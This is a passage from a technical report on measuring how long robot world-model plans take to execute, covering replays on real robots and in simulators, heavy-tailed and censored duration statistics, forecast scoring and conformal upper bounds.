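Macro-action size affects which class a plan falls into. On the robot arm, macro-actions with at least four dimensions usually produced valid plans, but larger ones let the search pick waypoints that were hard for the low-level planner to reach. A change to the planner could therefore lengthen the replays or cause more timeouts even if its predictions became more detailed.

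A researcher can test whether the planner or the controller is at fault by supplying better waypoints by hand. HWM does this on the arm's pick-and-place tasks, giving the planners an image of the moment of grasping in each task as an intermediate goal. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Planner | Intermediate goal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step planner | none | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | predicted | 70% | 60% |
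| One-step planner | manual | 80% | 80% |
| HWM | manual | 80% | 80% |
| Octo | manual | 20% | 10% |

The one-step planner uses the same kind of low-level model as HWM, so its rise from 0% to 80% shows that the low-level model can carry out the task when given a sensible target. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with HWM's predicted waypoints than with the manual ones. Octo, a robot policy trained on many demonstrations, mostly failed with the same manual images, which shows how much a replay's result depends on the controller.

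*Mind the Gap* reports a similar test of Hi-LeWM on Push-T, using later frames from recordings as the waypoints. The planner succeeded in 73% of attempts at goals 50 steps away. Recorded waypoints are useful for timing because the recording shows how long each jump originally took. Replaying them before timing waypoints generated by the search would show whether the controller is generally faster or slower than the recorded behaviour.

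Fresh seeds may add less information than expected. HWM ran each of 27 start-goal combinations five times on the real arm. All five trials had the same outcome in 21 combinations, and four of the five agreed in the other six. Repeating a task five times therefore gave little more information about the success rate than running it once, and new starting states would have been more informative. Arrival times could vary more than outcomes, though, because two successful trials may take different routes.

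### Comparing sampled states with rollouts

Farebrother and colleagues used simulator rollouts to check their geometric horizon models, which predict the state at a random, geometrically distributed time. They picked 256 random pairs of a starting state and a goal, and ran the policy 64 times for each pair. They sampled 2,048 of the visited states, drawing the time of each from a geometric distribution with $\gamma = 0.995$ (a mean of 200 steps). They then drew the same number of samples from the model and measured the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to coincide with those in the other.

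The test compared two ways of training the model. The newer method, which ties predictions at long horizons to those at shorter ones, reduced the distance in every environment. The largest improvement was in the biggest maze, where the distance for one type of policy fell 28%, from 7.29 to 5.25. At a mean horizon of 500 steps, samples from the older method missed the far end of the distribution. If a planner relied on those samples, its actual jumps would be shorter than its nominal ones.

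The check supports the claim that the model visits the right states in roughly the right proportions over a long horizon. But planning success rates were almost the same for the two methods, probably because the planner mostly uses jumps of 50 to 100 steps, and the older method was already accurate enough at those lengths.

The comparison doesn't measure how long any single jump takes. It uses only the positions of the rollout states, although their times are known, and the model's samples have no times. Suppose a robot walks up and down a corridor and passes the same door at steps 10, 30 and 50. A model could put exactly the right number of samples at the door, giving a distance of zero, without indicating which visit each sample represents. The distance is also in units of the state space, so 5.25 can't be converted into steps. The rollouts follow one policy at a time, so chains of several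 policies remain untested.

Keeping the step numbers from the same rollouts would let someone estimate when the agent tends to be near a sampled waypoint, as the posterior formula for a jump's duration requires. With 64 rollouts, the estimate would be rough for any place that few of them reach.

### Abstract actions on a real robot

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) compares jumps with their execution on a physical robot. The robot moves coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and can open or close the pot. One network compresses 50 steps of movement into one of 64 abstract actions, and a second jumps ahead to predict the state at the end of each action. The robot then carries out the action with the best predicted outcome.

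The prediction for one abstract action showed the ball moving from the dish to the pan, and the ball moved there when the robot carried out the action. The prediction for another showed red balls on both the dish and the pan, although the scene contained only one blue ball. That action corresponded to moving a ball out of the pot, and the demonstrations never included it with an empty pot. No controller could reach such a waypoint, so the jump to it has no meaningful duration.

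Across 164 trials, the robot achieved its goal 70.7% of the time. Fujii and Murata attribute most failures to inconsistent predictions, which sometimes led the robot to close its gripper on nothing and then make the movements for placing an object. The trials test whether a jump leads to the right place more than how long it takes, because every abstract action lasts 50 steps, or 10 seconds at the recording rate of five steps a second. Each trial was also limited to 50 steps, so a jump that needed 60 would have counted as a failure.

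### Simulators that differ from reality

A simulated robot may have stronger motors, less friction or no delay between command and movement, any of which can shorten a replay. For free movement, a few runs on the real robot may be enough to estimate a correction. Contact is harder to correct for, because a gripper that closes slightly late may have to start again. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that small errors in the timing of a contact can lead to qualitatively different outcomes. One precaution is to vary friction, mass and command delay from one replay to the next, which gives a range of times instead of one.

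Some researchers now replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model that generates video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model reproduced a robot arm's movements closely but had trouble with realistic object interaction. Times taken from replays in such a model are therefore more credible for reaching than for grasping or pushing.

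Most comparisons with reality measure task success. *PlayWorld* reports a correlation of 0.88 between real and predicted success rates, using 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones for each policy. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.87 after fine-tuning on real data, while its pretrained models tended to underestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that both of its world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model, so no single correction works for all of them.

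*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of overestimation. Given 240 fixed action sequences, the baseline world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions gives a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy whose true rate is 10%. A new training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against outcomes in a physics simulator rather than on a real robot.

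A replay would be shorter if the simulator let actions succeed that would fail in reality. If each attempt at a grasp takes 4 seconds and half of the attempts work, a robot that keeps trying needs 8 seconds on average. In a world model where 80% of attempts work, it needs an average of 5 seconds.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines agreement as the correlation between success rates in the world model and in reality. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish that the times are right, because a world model in which everything took twice as long could still score 1 if the time limit was long enough.

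Learned simulators also complicate the arrival test, because generated video contains no object positions to measure. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs robot policies for 40 frames inside various world models and scores the results with an automated judge. A timing study would need a judge that can identify the frame of arrival, which is harder. The paper also notes that the policy chooses each action from the generated frames, so its actions can differ between world models. Two simulators can therefore give different times for the same frozen waypoints partly because the controller acted differently in each. Running one fixed list of actions in both would separate this effect from differences in the physics.

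### From simulator steps to seconds

Multiplying the number of environment steps $n$ by the length of a step, $\Delta$, gives only the time the robot spends moving. A simulator normally stands still while the planner computes, but the real world doesn't. *ACAP* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, measures elapsed time from the start of execution and includes reasoning, computation, waiting, movement and recovery. If a robot has to stop for each computation, its total time is

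$$T = n\Delta + \sum_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the length of the $j$-th pause. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) gives realistic values for a robot whose planner sends waypoints to a separate action network. That network adds about 160 milliseconds to each request and data transport about 7, on top of the planning itself. A replay of 200 steps at 20 steps a second represents 10 seconds of movement. With a request every 10 steps, the pauses would add at least 3.3 seconds. Fujii and Murata's robot is at the other extreme, since evaluating all 64 abstract actions takes 2.4 milliseconds and the movement that follows takes 10 seconds.

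If the robot keeps moving while it computes, adding every pause overestimates the total. The safest method is to time complete cycles on the real hardware. *PredActor* does this for its controller, and separately times the network alone, the network plus the processing of a new robot state, and the whole cycle up to the finished action. It doesn't add up percentiles from different stages, because one stage's slowest moments may not coincide with another's.

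## Reporting uncertain and heavy-tailed time estimates

Probes, duration heads and replays all give uncertain durations for the jumps in a plan, and the plan's span is the sum of those durations. The uncertainty of the total depends on how the jumps influence one another and how often a jump takes far longer than usual. If very long jumps are possible, even an average over thousands of runs can be misleading.

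### Adding up the jumps

The mean of a plan's total is the sum of its jumps' means, even if a slow jump makes the next one slower. Quantiles don't add up this way, and summing them can give a figure that is too high or too low. Adding the 95th percentiles gave far too high a figure for five jumps that each take 10 steps with probability 0.9 and 1,000 steps otherwise. If the long outcome has a probability of only 4%, each jump's 95th percentile is 10 steps, and the five add up to 50. But at least one of five independent jumps is long 18% of the time, and the 95th percentile of the total is 1,040 steps.

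Adding the 99th percentiles of each jump's duration gives a safe but usually high upper bound on the total time. In a plan of five jumps, each jump exceeds its own 99th percentile at most 1% of the time, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. The total is therefore no more than the sum of the five percentiles at least 95% of the time, whether or not the jumps are independent.

Shared causes of delay, such as the weak battery mentioned earlier, leave the mean of the total unchanged but widen its distribution. If jump $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, the variance of the total is

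$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i T_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(T_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(T_i, T_j).$$

If five jumps each have a standard deviation of 10 steps, the total has a standard deviation of 22 steps when the jumps are independent, 39 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 50 when they are perfectly correlated. A simulation can account for this correlation by drawing the shared cause, such as the battery level, and then each duration given that cause. Replays of whole plans include the dependence automatically if the cause varies between replays, but a simulator that always starts with a full battery will not show the effect of a weak one.

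### Why some waits are very long

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Geometric jumps, whose totals have the negative binomial distribution given earlier, are not heavy-tailed, but real delays can be, for at least three reasons.

One is having to start again after a failure. Jelenković and Tan (2007), in *Characterizing Heavy-Tailed Distributions Induced by Retransmissions*, analyse a job that needs an uninterrupted period of random length $L$. If an interruption comes too soon, the whole job starts again from the beginning. The time to completion can then follow a power law even when very long jobs and very long quiet periods are both exponentially rare. If

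$$\ln P(L > x) \approx \alpha \ln P(A > x)$$

for large $x$, where $A$ is the length of a quiet period, then the probability that the job takes longer than $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$.

For example, suppose a robot's tasks need 20 uninterrupted seconds on average, bumps send the robot back to the start every 30 seconds on average, and both times are exponentially distributed. Then $\alpha = 30/20 = 1.5$. A task that needs 20 uninterrupted seconds takes 28 seconds on average, including failed attempts. One that needs 120 takes about 27 minutes on average, because the robot rarely goes that long without a bump. Only one task in 400 needs 120 seconds or more, but such tasks help raise the mean completion time from 20 seconds to 60.

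The heavy tail appears because a hard task stays hard on every attempt. If every grasp instead succeeded with probability one half, regardless of what happened before, the number of attempts would be geometric and long runs of failures would be exponentially rare. Jelenković and Tan suggest saving progress at checkpoints and dividing long jobs into shorter ones. A plan's waypoints can serve as checkpoints if the robot resumes from the last one it reached.

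Rare obstacles can also produce heavy tails. *Counting-Based Search* (2014), a paper on programs that solve combinatorial puzzles, describes searches that occasionally enter a region needing exponentially more time than the others. Random restarts largely avoid this. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) found heavy-tailed search times when learned networks guided a planner for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Restarts could make the running time orders of magnitude shorter than the average.

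These are computing times, but similar reasoning applies to a robot in a dead end. Starting again helps if the robot can take a different route, but wastes time if it has to repeat the same task. An agent that replans may therefore escape a delay that would trap it under a frozen plan, so the durations of frozen-plan replays can have heavier tails than those of the agent's normal behaviour.

Finally, a mixture of ordinary waiting times can be heavy-tailed. Suppose that a door opens at a constant rate in any one building, so the wait there is exponential, but that the rate varies between buildings. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and rate parameter $b$, the wait in a randomly chosen building satisfies

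$$P(T > t) = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^{k}.$$

This is a shifted Pareto distribution. *Parameter variability can produce heavy tails in a model* (2025) traces this standard result to Harris and Singpurwalla (1968). With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 15$, the average rate is 0.1 openings per step, which suggests a wait of 10 steps, but the mean wait is 30.

The longer the robot waits, the less likely the door is to open at the next moment, because a long wait is evidence that the building has slow doors. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out this falling probability for the same distribution. In the example, the expected remaining wait is 30 steps at the start and 300 steps after the robot has waited 135. If the duration were geometric, the expected remaining wait would stay the same throughout.

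### A jump with a Pareto duration

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law. Suppose a jump takes at least 10 steps and has a tail exponent of $\alpha = 1.5$:

$$P(T > t) = \left(\frac{10}{t}\right)^{1.5}, \qquad t \ge 10.$$

The time exceeded with probability $p$ is $10\,p^{-1/1.5}$, and the mean is $10\alpha/(\alpha-1) = 30$. The table compares this jump with an exponentially distributed jump with the same mean.

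| | Pareto (steps) | Exponential (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 | 21 |
| Mean | 30 | 30 |
| 95th percentile | 74 | 90 |
| 99th percentile | 215 | 138 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1,000 | 207 |

The Pareto jump looks like the quicker and safer of the two up to the 95th percentile, so someone who checked only the mean and the 95th percentile would choose it. However, one run in a thousand takes at least 1,000 steps.

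The variance of the Pareto jump is infinite, as it is for any tail exponent of 2 or less. The standard deviation of any sample is still a finite number, but it tends to grow as more runs come in. The usual interval of two standard errors around an average is therefore unreliable. Halving the typical error of the average takes about eight times as many runs, compared with four times for a jump with finite variance. A formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows where the time goes: the longest 1% of these jumps account for 22% of all the steps. (That paper's exponent describes the probability density, so it is one higher than the tail exponent here and would be 2.5 for this jump.)

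### Five jumps and one long delay

Five independent Pareto jumps take 150 steps on average. For a total above 1,000, one very long jump is usually enough. The probability that the longest of the five exceeds 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

The total is slightly more likely than the largest jump alone to exceed 1,000 steps, with a probability of about 0.6%, because the other four jumps add roughly 100 steps. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) gives the rule for independent heavy-tailed terms that, far enough into the tail, the sum and its largest term have the same probability of exceeding a threshold. If the five jumps were exponentially distributed with the same mean, their total would exceed 1,000 steps in only about two of every ten billion plans, because the jumps would have to be unusually long together.

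A single long jump is therefore the probable cause of a very long replay, so the timing records should include each jump's duration as well as the total. The rule can fail when the jumps share a cause of delay. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how dependent the jumps can be before it fails. In the extreme case, all five jumps have the same duration, so the total exceeds 1,000 whenever that duration exceeds 200. The probability is then 1.1%, nearly double the figure for independent jumps.

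### When the mean is infinite

If the tail exponent is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. For the interrupted robot, this would happen if bumps came every 20 seconds or more often. Any finite set of runs still has an average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average varies so much between experiments that it can't reliably predict the average of the next set of runs.

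A time limit can hide an infinite mean. If a jump's duration follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10 steps and an exponent of 1, a researcher who stops every run at 200 steps and counts the unfinished ones as 200 gets an expected average of 40 steps. The average rises to 63 with a limit of 2,000 and 86 with a limit of 20,000. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds about 23 steps, so the average depends on the limit as much as on the jump. The quantiles remain finite, with a median of 20 steps, a 95th percentile of 200 and a 99th of 1,000.

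Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that, for independent Pareto durations with infinite mean, every quantile of the total is higher than the sum of the individual durations' quantiles at the same level. The average jump length in a five-jump plan is therefore more likely than the length of a single jump to exceed any given threshold above the minimum. With geometric jumps, by contrast, the total becomes relatively more predictable as the number of jumps grows.

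Chen and colleagues also show that if the mean is finite, the sum of the individual jumps' quantiles can't be below the total's quantile at every level. With an exponent of 1.5, adding the medians of five jumps gives 79 steps, which is below the median of the total. Adding their 99.9th percentiles gives 5,000 steps, well above the total's 99.9th percentile of about 3,000.

### Runs that the time limit cuts short

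Suppose a researcher replays the jump with exponent 1.5 many times and stops each run at 200 steps. Only 1.1% of runs hit the limit, but leaving them out gives an estimated mean of 23.6 steps, more than a fifth below the true mean of 30, because they would have taken 600 steps on average. Counting each of them as 200 steps gives 25.5, which is still too low.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each stopped run as a lower bound. It estimates the survival function $S(t) = P(T > t)$, the probability that a run is still going after $t$ steps, as

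$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs finish at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs are still under observation just before it. Each factor is the estimated chance of getting past one finishing time, given that the run has lasted that long. A stopped run counts in $n_i$ until it stops and then drops out.

Kaplan and Meier (1958) illustrate the method with eight observations in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. Here we treat each observation as a replay and each tenth of a month as one step. Four replays finish, after 8, 31, 54 and 92 steps. The researcher stops the other four after 10, 27, 70 and 121 steps.

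| Finishing time (steps) | Runs under observation just before | Factor | Estimated chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 31 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.700 |
| 54 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 92 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.263 |

The estimated chance of lasting longer first falls below one half at 92 steps, so that is the estimated median. The median of the four finished runs alone is about 43. Eight runs are too few for a precise estimate, however. Kaplan and Meier use the approximation

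$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat S(t)\big) \approx \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{t_i \le t} \frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i - d_i)},$$

which gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the estimate of 0.525.

The curve is undefined after the last stopped run, at 121 steps, and the survival probability at later times could be anywhere from 0 to 0.263. If every run has the same limit, the estimator is the share of runs still going at each moment and gives no information beyond the limit.

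The method assumes that when a run is stopped doesn't depend on how long it would have taken to finish. This holds for a fixed time limit, but not if an operator stops runs that look stuck, in which case the remaining runs make the agent look faster than it is. Kaplan and Meier point out that such dependence can't be detected from the recorded times and labels alone. HWM's Push-T budgets cause a similar problem because they are longer for more distant goals, which also take longer to reach. Estimating a separate curve for each goal distance avoids this problem.

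### A mean up to a stated limit

The full mean depends on the part of the curve that a time limit hides. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* notes that the data determine the full mean without extrapolation only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation period. The restricted mean avoids the difficulty by counting every duration above a chosen limit $L$ as $L$:

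$$\mu_L = \mathbb{E}[\min(T, L)] = \int_0^L S(t)\,dt.$$

The restricted mean equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit $L$. For the Pareto jump, it is 25.5 steps with $L = 200$, 28.0 with $L = 1{,}000$ and 29.4 with $L = 10{,}000$. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for summarizing clinical trials because it is valid for any distribution, and insist that the limit be stated. Kaplan and Meier say that reports of it should also give the share of cases that outlast the limit. In their example, the mean up to 100 steps is 66 steps, and an estimated 26% of runs are still going at step 100.

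*OSCAR* counts a failed run as 3,600 seconds, so its mean time is a restricted mean. This mean is legitimate if it is reported with the limit and the failure rate, and it can be compared with another planner's mean only if both use the same limit.

### Runs that can never finish

A robot that knocks the object off the table will never place it on the shelf. Censoring such a run at the fall implies that it would otherwise have finished like the runs still under way. Statisticians call the fall a competing risk, an event that prevents the event of interest or changes its probability.

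Suppose 40 of 100 replays reach the waypoint at step 20. At step 30, half of the remaining 60 drop the object out of reach. At step 40, 15 of the remaining 30 reach the waypoint, and the other 15 are still running at the time limit. By step 40, 55% of the replays have reached the waypoint.

If we count the drops as censored runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that has not arrived by step 40 is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which suggests that 70% have arrived. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have read such a figure as the probability in an ideal world without the competing event, which here would be a world where the robot never drops anything.

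Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, describe a two-step calculation that gives the correct share:

1. Estimate the probability that a run has had neither event, treating arrivals and drops alike as events. It is 1 before step 20, 0.6 after the first arrivals and 0.3 after the drops.
2. At each arrival time, multiply the probability just before it by the fraction of active runs that arrive, and add the results: $1 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.

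The result is the cumulative incidence of arrival, whose final level is the fraction of runs that ever arrive. A median arrival time over all runs exists only if that fraction reaches one half. If any runs can never arrive, the mean arrival time over all runs is infinite, so a useful summary reports the arrival probability separately from the typical time among runs that arrive. For HWM's most distant Push-T goals, 39% of runs have no arrival time, so no percentile above the 61st can be estimated.

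Training labels such as THICK's should likewise record which event ended an interval.

### Checking a predicted distribution

The held-out test described for duration heads measures coverage, the share of jumps that finish within a predicted quantile. If the predicted 95th percentile is correct, coverage over 200 independent jumps can easily fall anywhere between 92% and 98% by chance. For the 99th percentile, only two of the 200 jumps should exceed the prediction, so the test has little power.

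A model can pass the coverage test without being useful. If it predicts the same 95th percentile for every jump, its coverage is perfect as long as that figure is correct across all jumps, but its predictions don't distinguish quick jumps from slow ones. A proper scoring rule rewards both coverage and precision, because the true distribution gets the best expected score.

The appropriate score for a single quantile is the pinball loss $\mathcal{L}_q$, which also trains quantile heads. Suppose a forecaster predicts the exponential jump in the table when the Pareto one is true. At the 95th percentile, the expected loss is 9.67 steps, about 1% higher than the 9.55 for the correct prediction. At the 99.9th percentile, the losses are 4.57 and 2.97. The score can therefore reveal the error in the tail, but only at a suitable quantile level and with thousands of test jumps.

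The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. For a predicted cumulative distribution $F$ and an observed duration $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\big)^2\,dy,$$

where the indicator is 1 from the observed duration onwards and 0 before it. Lower is better, and the score is in steps. If the prediction is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. For a jump that takes 20 or 200 steps with equal probability, a prediction of 110 scores 90 every time. A prediction that gives each outcome a probability of one half scores 45.

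The CRPS says little about the tail. Suppose a model predicts the Pareto jump correctly up to 200 steps but rules out anything longer, putting the remaining 1.1% of the probability at exactly 200. Its expected score is worse than the true distribution's by

$$\int_{200}^{\infty} \left(\frac{10}{y}\right)^{3} dy = 0.0125 \text{ steps}.$$

The true distribution scores 15 steps on average, so giving a 1,000-step delay zero probability worsens the model's score by less than 0.1%. The problem is general. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes how to give a forecast the wrong tail while keeping its expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, and presents a theorem that extends the doubt to collections of scores.

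Researchers disagree about how much a weighted score helps. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of weather forecasts, evaluates extremes with a version of the CRPS that integrates only beyond a chosen threshold. It also reports the ordinary score, because the weighted one ignores errors on the other side of the threshold. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) concludes that averages of the CRPS seem unable to tell different tails apart, whatever the weighting. The Pareto example supports the 2019 conclusion, since with a threshold of 200 steps the true distribution scores 4.46 and the truncated one 4.47.

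Counting long jumps is a more effective way to check the tail. The truncated model predicts that no jump will last longer than 200 steps, but about 11 in every 1,000 do. The check should compare the predicted and observed numbers of jumps above several long thresholds. These thresholds can't exceed the time limit, because test runs that stop at 200 steps can't be used to check a prediction about 1,000 steps.

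### Upper bounds from past errors

A user may want an upper bound on a plan's duration that holds even if the predicted distribution is wrong. Split conformal prediction supplies one from the model's errors on past plans:

1. Train the duration model on one set of data and leave it unchanged.
2. Use it to predict the durations $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_n$ of $n$ other plans, time those plans, and compute the ratios $r_i = T_i / \hat u_i$.
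3. For a bound that should hold with probability $1-\delta$, sort the ratios and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
4. Multiply the prediction for a new plan by that ratio.

With 99 past plans and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest ratio is 1.8 and the model predicts 120 steps for a new plan, the bound is 216 steps.

The method requires the past plans and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new ratio is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for heavy-tailed durations, even those with infinite mean. A 95% bound requires at least 19 past plans, a 99% bound at least 99, and a 99.9% bound at least 999.

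The guarantee is an average over plans, so the bound may fail more often on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Exchangeability also fails easily. Recorded jumps are not exchangeable with jumps that a search generates, so the past plans should come from the same planner, controller and range of tasks as the new one. Repeated replays from one starting state tend to resemble one another, so each starting state should contribute only one run. Timing whole plans is also better than timing single jumps, because bounds on single jumps don't add up to an equally reliable bound on the total.

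Censored runs complicate step 2 because their true durations are unknown. Most published extensions focus on lower bounds. Applying the ordinary method to the recorded times gives a valid lower bound on the true duration, since a stopped run's recorded time never exceeds its true duration. The bound may be much too low, and *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (2024) notes that this approach does not give a valid upper bound. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) obtains tighter lower bounds by focusing on cases with long observation times. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (2022) explains that a low bound may still mean either a short duration or a lack of data.

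For deadlines, an upper bound is more useful. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) proposes two-sided intervals for general patterns of censoring, while the two-sided method of 2024 gives an upper bound only for cases that sufficiently resemble the uncensored ones. A cruder approach is to treat every stopped run as infinitely long. This can only raise the ratio chosen in step 3, so the upper bound remains valid. With a limit of 200 steps, about 1.1% of the Pareto runs would count as infinite. With a few hundred runs, a 95% bound would almost always be finite, but a 99% bound would often be infinite, as it should be when the data don't support a finite one.

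### When no run exceeds the bound

Suppose none of $n$ independent runs takes longer than some bound. If each run had probability $p$ of exceeding it, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ runs exceeds a given length, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of exceeding it at about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. If 300 runs all stay under 1,000 steps, the upper limit on the chance of exceeding 1,000 steps is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, all under 1,000 steps. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence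 levels, and at 99% confidence the limit is about $4.6/n$.

For the Pareto jump, each run has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1,000 steps, so there is about a 74% chance that none of 300 runs will. Seeing no long runs in such a sample therefore doesn't show that they are impossible.

The runs must be independent and long enough to reach the bound. A run stopped at 200 steps doesn't count as one that stayed under 1,000. Repeated runs of the same task may also agree on whether they exceed the bound. If they agreed as closely as HWM's arm trials did on success, 135 runs of 27 tasks with none over the bound would support a limit nearer 11% than the 2% the rule gives for 135 independent runs.

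### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a time estimate. The example entries are typical results for 1,000 replays of the Pareto jump with a limit of 200 steps.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and clock | environment steps of 0.1 seconds at a fixed control rate, excluding planning time |
| Kind of span | executed span of one jump with a fixed waypoint and a named controller |
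| Runs | 1,000, each from a different starting state |
| Time limit | 200 steps |
| Censored runs | 11 of 1,000, or 1.1% (95% interval 0.55% to 2.0%) |
| Runs that can never finish | none identified |
| Median | 16 steps (95% interval 15 to 17) |
| 95th percentile | 74 steps (95% interval 63 to 91) |
| 99th percentile | more than 200 steps |
| Mean up to the time limit | 25.5 steps |
| Probability of exceeding 1,000 steps | at most 2.0% with no tail assumption; about 0.1% with the assumption below |
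| Tail assumption | power law with exponent 1.5 continues beyond 200 steps |

The entries for a predicted span should also include the quantiles' coverage on held-out jumps. Those for an implied span should give the settings and assumptions behind the figure, since there may be no runs to count.

The intervals for the median and the 95th percentile need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so they are valid even when the variance is infinite. Among 1,000 independent runs, the number that fall below the true 95th percentile has a binomial distribution, so that percentile lies between about the 936th and the 964th shortest run with 95% confidence.

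The tail assumption matters most when the bound lies beyond the time limit. All the runs in the example stop at 200 steps, so any more precise figure for 1,000 steps is an extrapolation. If 1.1% of runs exceed 200 steps and the tail exponent is 1.5, about 0.1% exceed 1,000. An exponent of 1 doubles that to 0.2%, while an exponential tail with a mean excess of 30 steps reduces it to practically zero. We can't tell which is right from the 11 stopped runs, because we don't know how long they would have lasted. A power law that fits shorter durations may also fail at longer ones. *Distribution of the Number of Retransmissions of Bounded Documents* (2012) shows that when jobs have a maximum size, the number of retries follows a power law over a range and then falls exponentially. Robot tasks often have a maximum size too, so a power law may overstate the longest delays. Raising the time limit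 for even a few hundred runs would give direct evidence about the tail.

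## Comparing the four methods and using them to enforce a time limit

Decoding, probes and duration heads estimate how much time a plan is predicted to cover, while simulator replays measure how much time it takes when executed. The methods also differ in what they require and how they fail. The table compares them for planners whose jumps vary in length. If every jump has the same fixed length, multiplying that length by the number of jumps takes less work than any of the four methods.

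| Method | Span it estimates | Access needed | Labels needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | predicted, judged from pictures | encoder, waypoints, recordings | none for the decoder; known speeds or timestamps to judge time | training a decoder, then a person's time for each plan | the same pictures can be any time apart |
| Probe | predicted, at the pace of the recordings | encoder, waypoints, recordings | step counts from recordings | training a small network; almost nothing per plan | waypoints or behaviour unlike the recordings |
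| Duration head | predicted, as the model's own output | the world model's training code and data | a duration for every training jump | extra training; almost nothing per plan | macro-actions that the search invents |
| Replay | executed, with one controller | waypoints, controller, resettable simulator | none, but an arrival test | up to hundreds of simulator runs per plan | slow controllers and unfinished runs |

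No published study appears to have timed the same plans with all four methods, so the table combines results from separate studies of different planners. Some entries are inferred rather than measured.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Singh used frozen versions of LeWorldModel in a two-room navigation task, and fitted a small decoder that outputs the agent's position and a probe that predicts how many steps apart two recorded frames were. For two positions a given distance apart, the probe predicts about 24% more steps if the dividing wall lies between them. The distance between the decoded positions is the same either way, so a time estimated from that distance would be too short for trips through the door.

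Singh's simulator runs suggest that probes can also overestimate. When the planner minimized the probe's output, it typically took 24 to 49 steps to reach goals that lay 100 steps ahead in a recording. A probe that reproduced the recorded gaps perfectly would have overestimated the length of those trips by a factor of two to four. These results come from one environment and one training run per model. Singh used the decoder and the probe to score plans, not to time them, because every plan in the study covered exactly 25 steps.

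Ren and colleagues also used both a probe and replays, but for separate purposes. Their probe explained 60% of the variance in the recorded gap between two Push-T latents. The test set had eight equally common gaps, from 5 to 100 steps, so the typical error was about 20 steps, which would be tolerable for a 100-step jump but would make the probe useless for a 10-step one.

### An invented plan on which the methods disagree

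Suppose a planner proposes five jumps. Its duration head predicts 60 steps in total, and a probe that sees only the latent states predicts 90. A researcher replays the plan 40 times with a limit of 500 steps, and ten runs don't finish. Counting those ten as longer than the limit, the median is 110 steps. All of these numbers are invented, as are the figures for each jump:

| Jump | Duration head | Probe | A 110-step replay | Runs that never reached the waypoint |
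|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 37 | 52 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0 |

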